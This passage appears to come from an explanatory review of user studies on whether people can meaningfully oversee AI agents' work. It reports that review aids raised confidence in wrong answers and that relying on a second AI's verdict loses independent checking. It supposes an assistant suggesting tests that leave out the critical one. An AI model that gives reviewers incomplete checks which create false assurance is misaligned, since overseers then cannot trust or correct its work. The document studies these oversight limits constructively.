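The opposing view is that people will approve what they can't check, and that help will make them more comfortable doing so. The third Magentic-UI study fits this view, because the new display raised confidence in wrong answers without clearly improving accuracy. In five of the coding tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Other participants asked the agent to check its own code. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving users final approval isn't enough to make them meaningfully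 responsible for the work.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether experts' judgements can be broken into checks that a non-expert can make. The refund test is easy to run, but somebody has to realise that refunds matter. If an assistant suggests ten tests and leaves that one out, the reviewer will be more confident without knowing any more about whether refunds work. For some work, such as the design of a large computer system, there may be no short list of tests that shows whether the design is good. A reviewer who then relies on a second AI's verdict no longer provides an independent check, and the second AI may miss the same problems as the first.

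People will still need to answer some questions however capable the agents become. Aquarium prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed about which to use. One wanted the average price, one wanted the highest, and one wanted only weekend prices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to stay important for this reason, but knowing which price to use doesn't help someone find a hidden arithmetic error.

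None of these studies tested people on work that experts can't judge, because the researchers had to know the right answers. They could approximate that situation by having beginners review an agent's code with an AI assistant and having experts mark the results. If the beginners' success rate rose from 17% to near the advanced programmers' 57%, that would be good evidence that AI help can make up for missing expertise. If only their confidence rose, experts reviewing work beyond their own ability would probably also become more confident without doing better.
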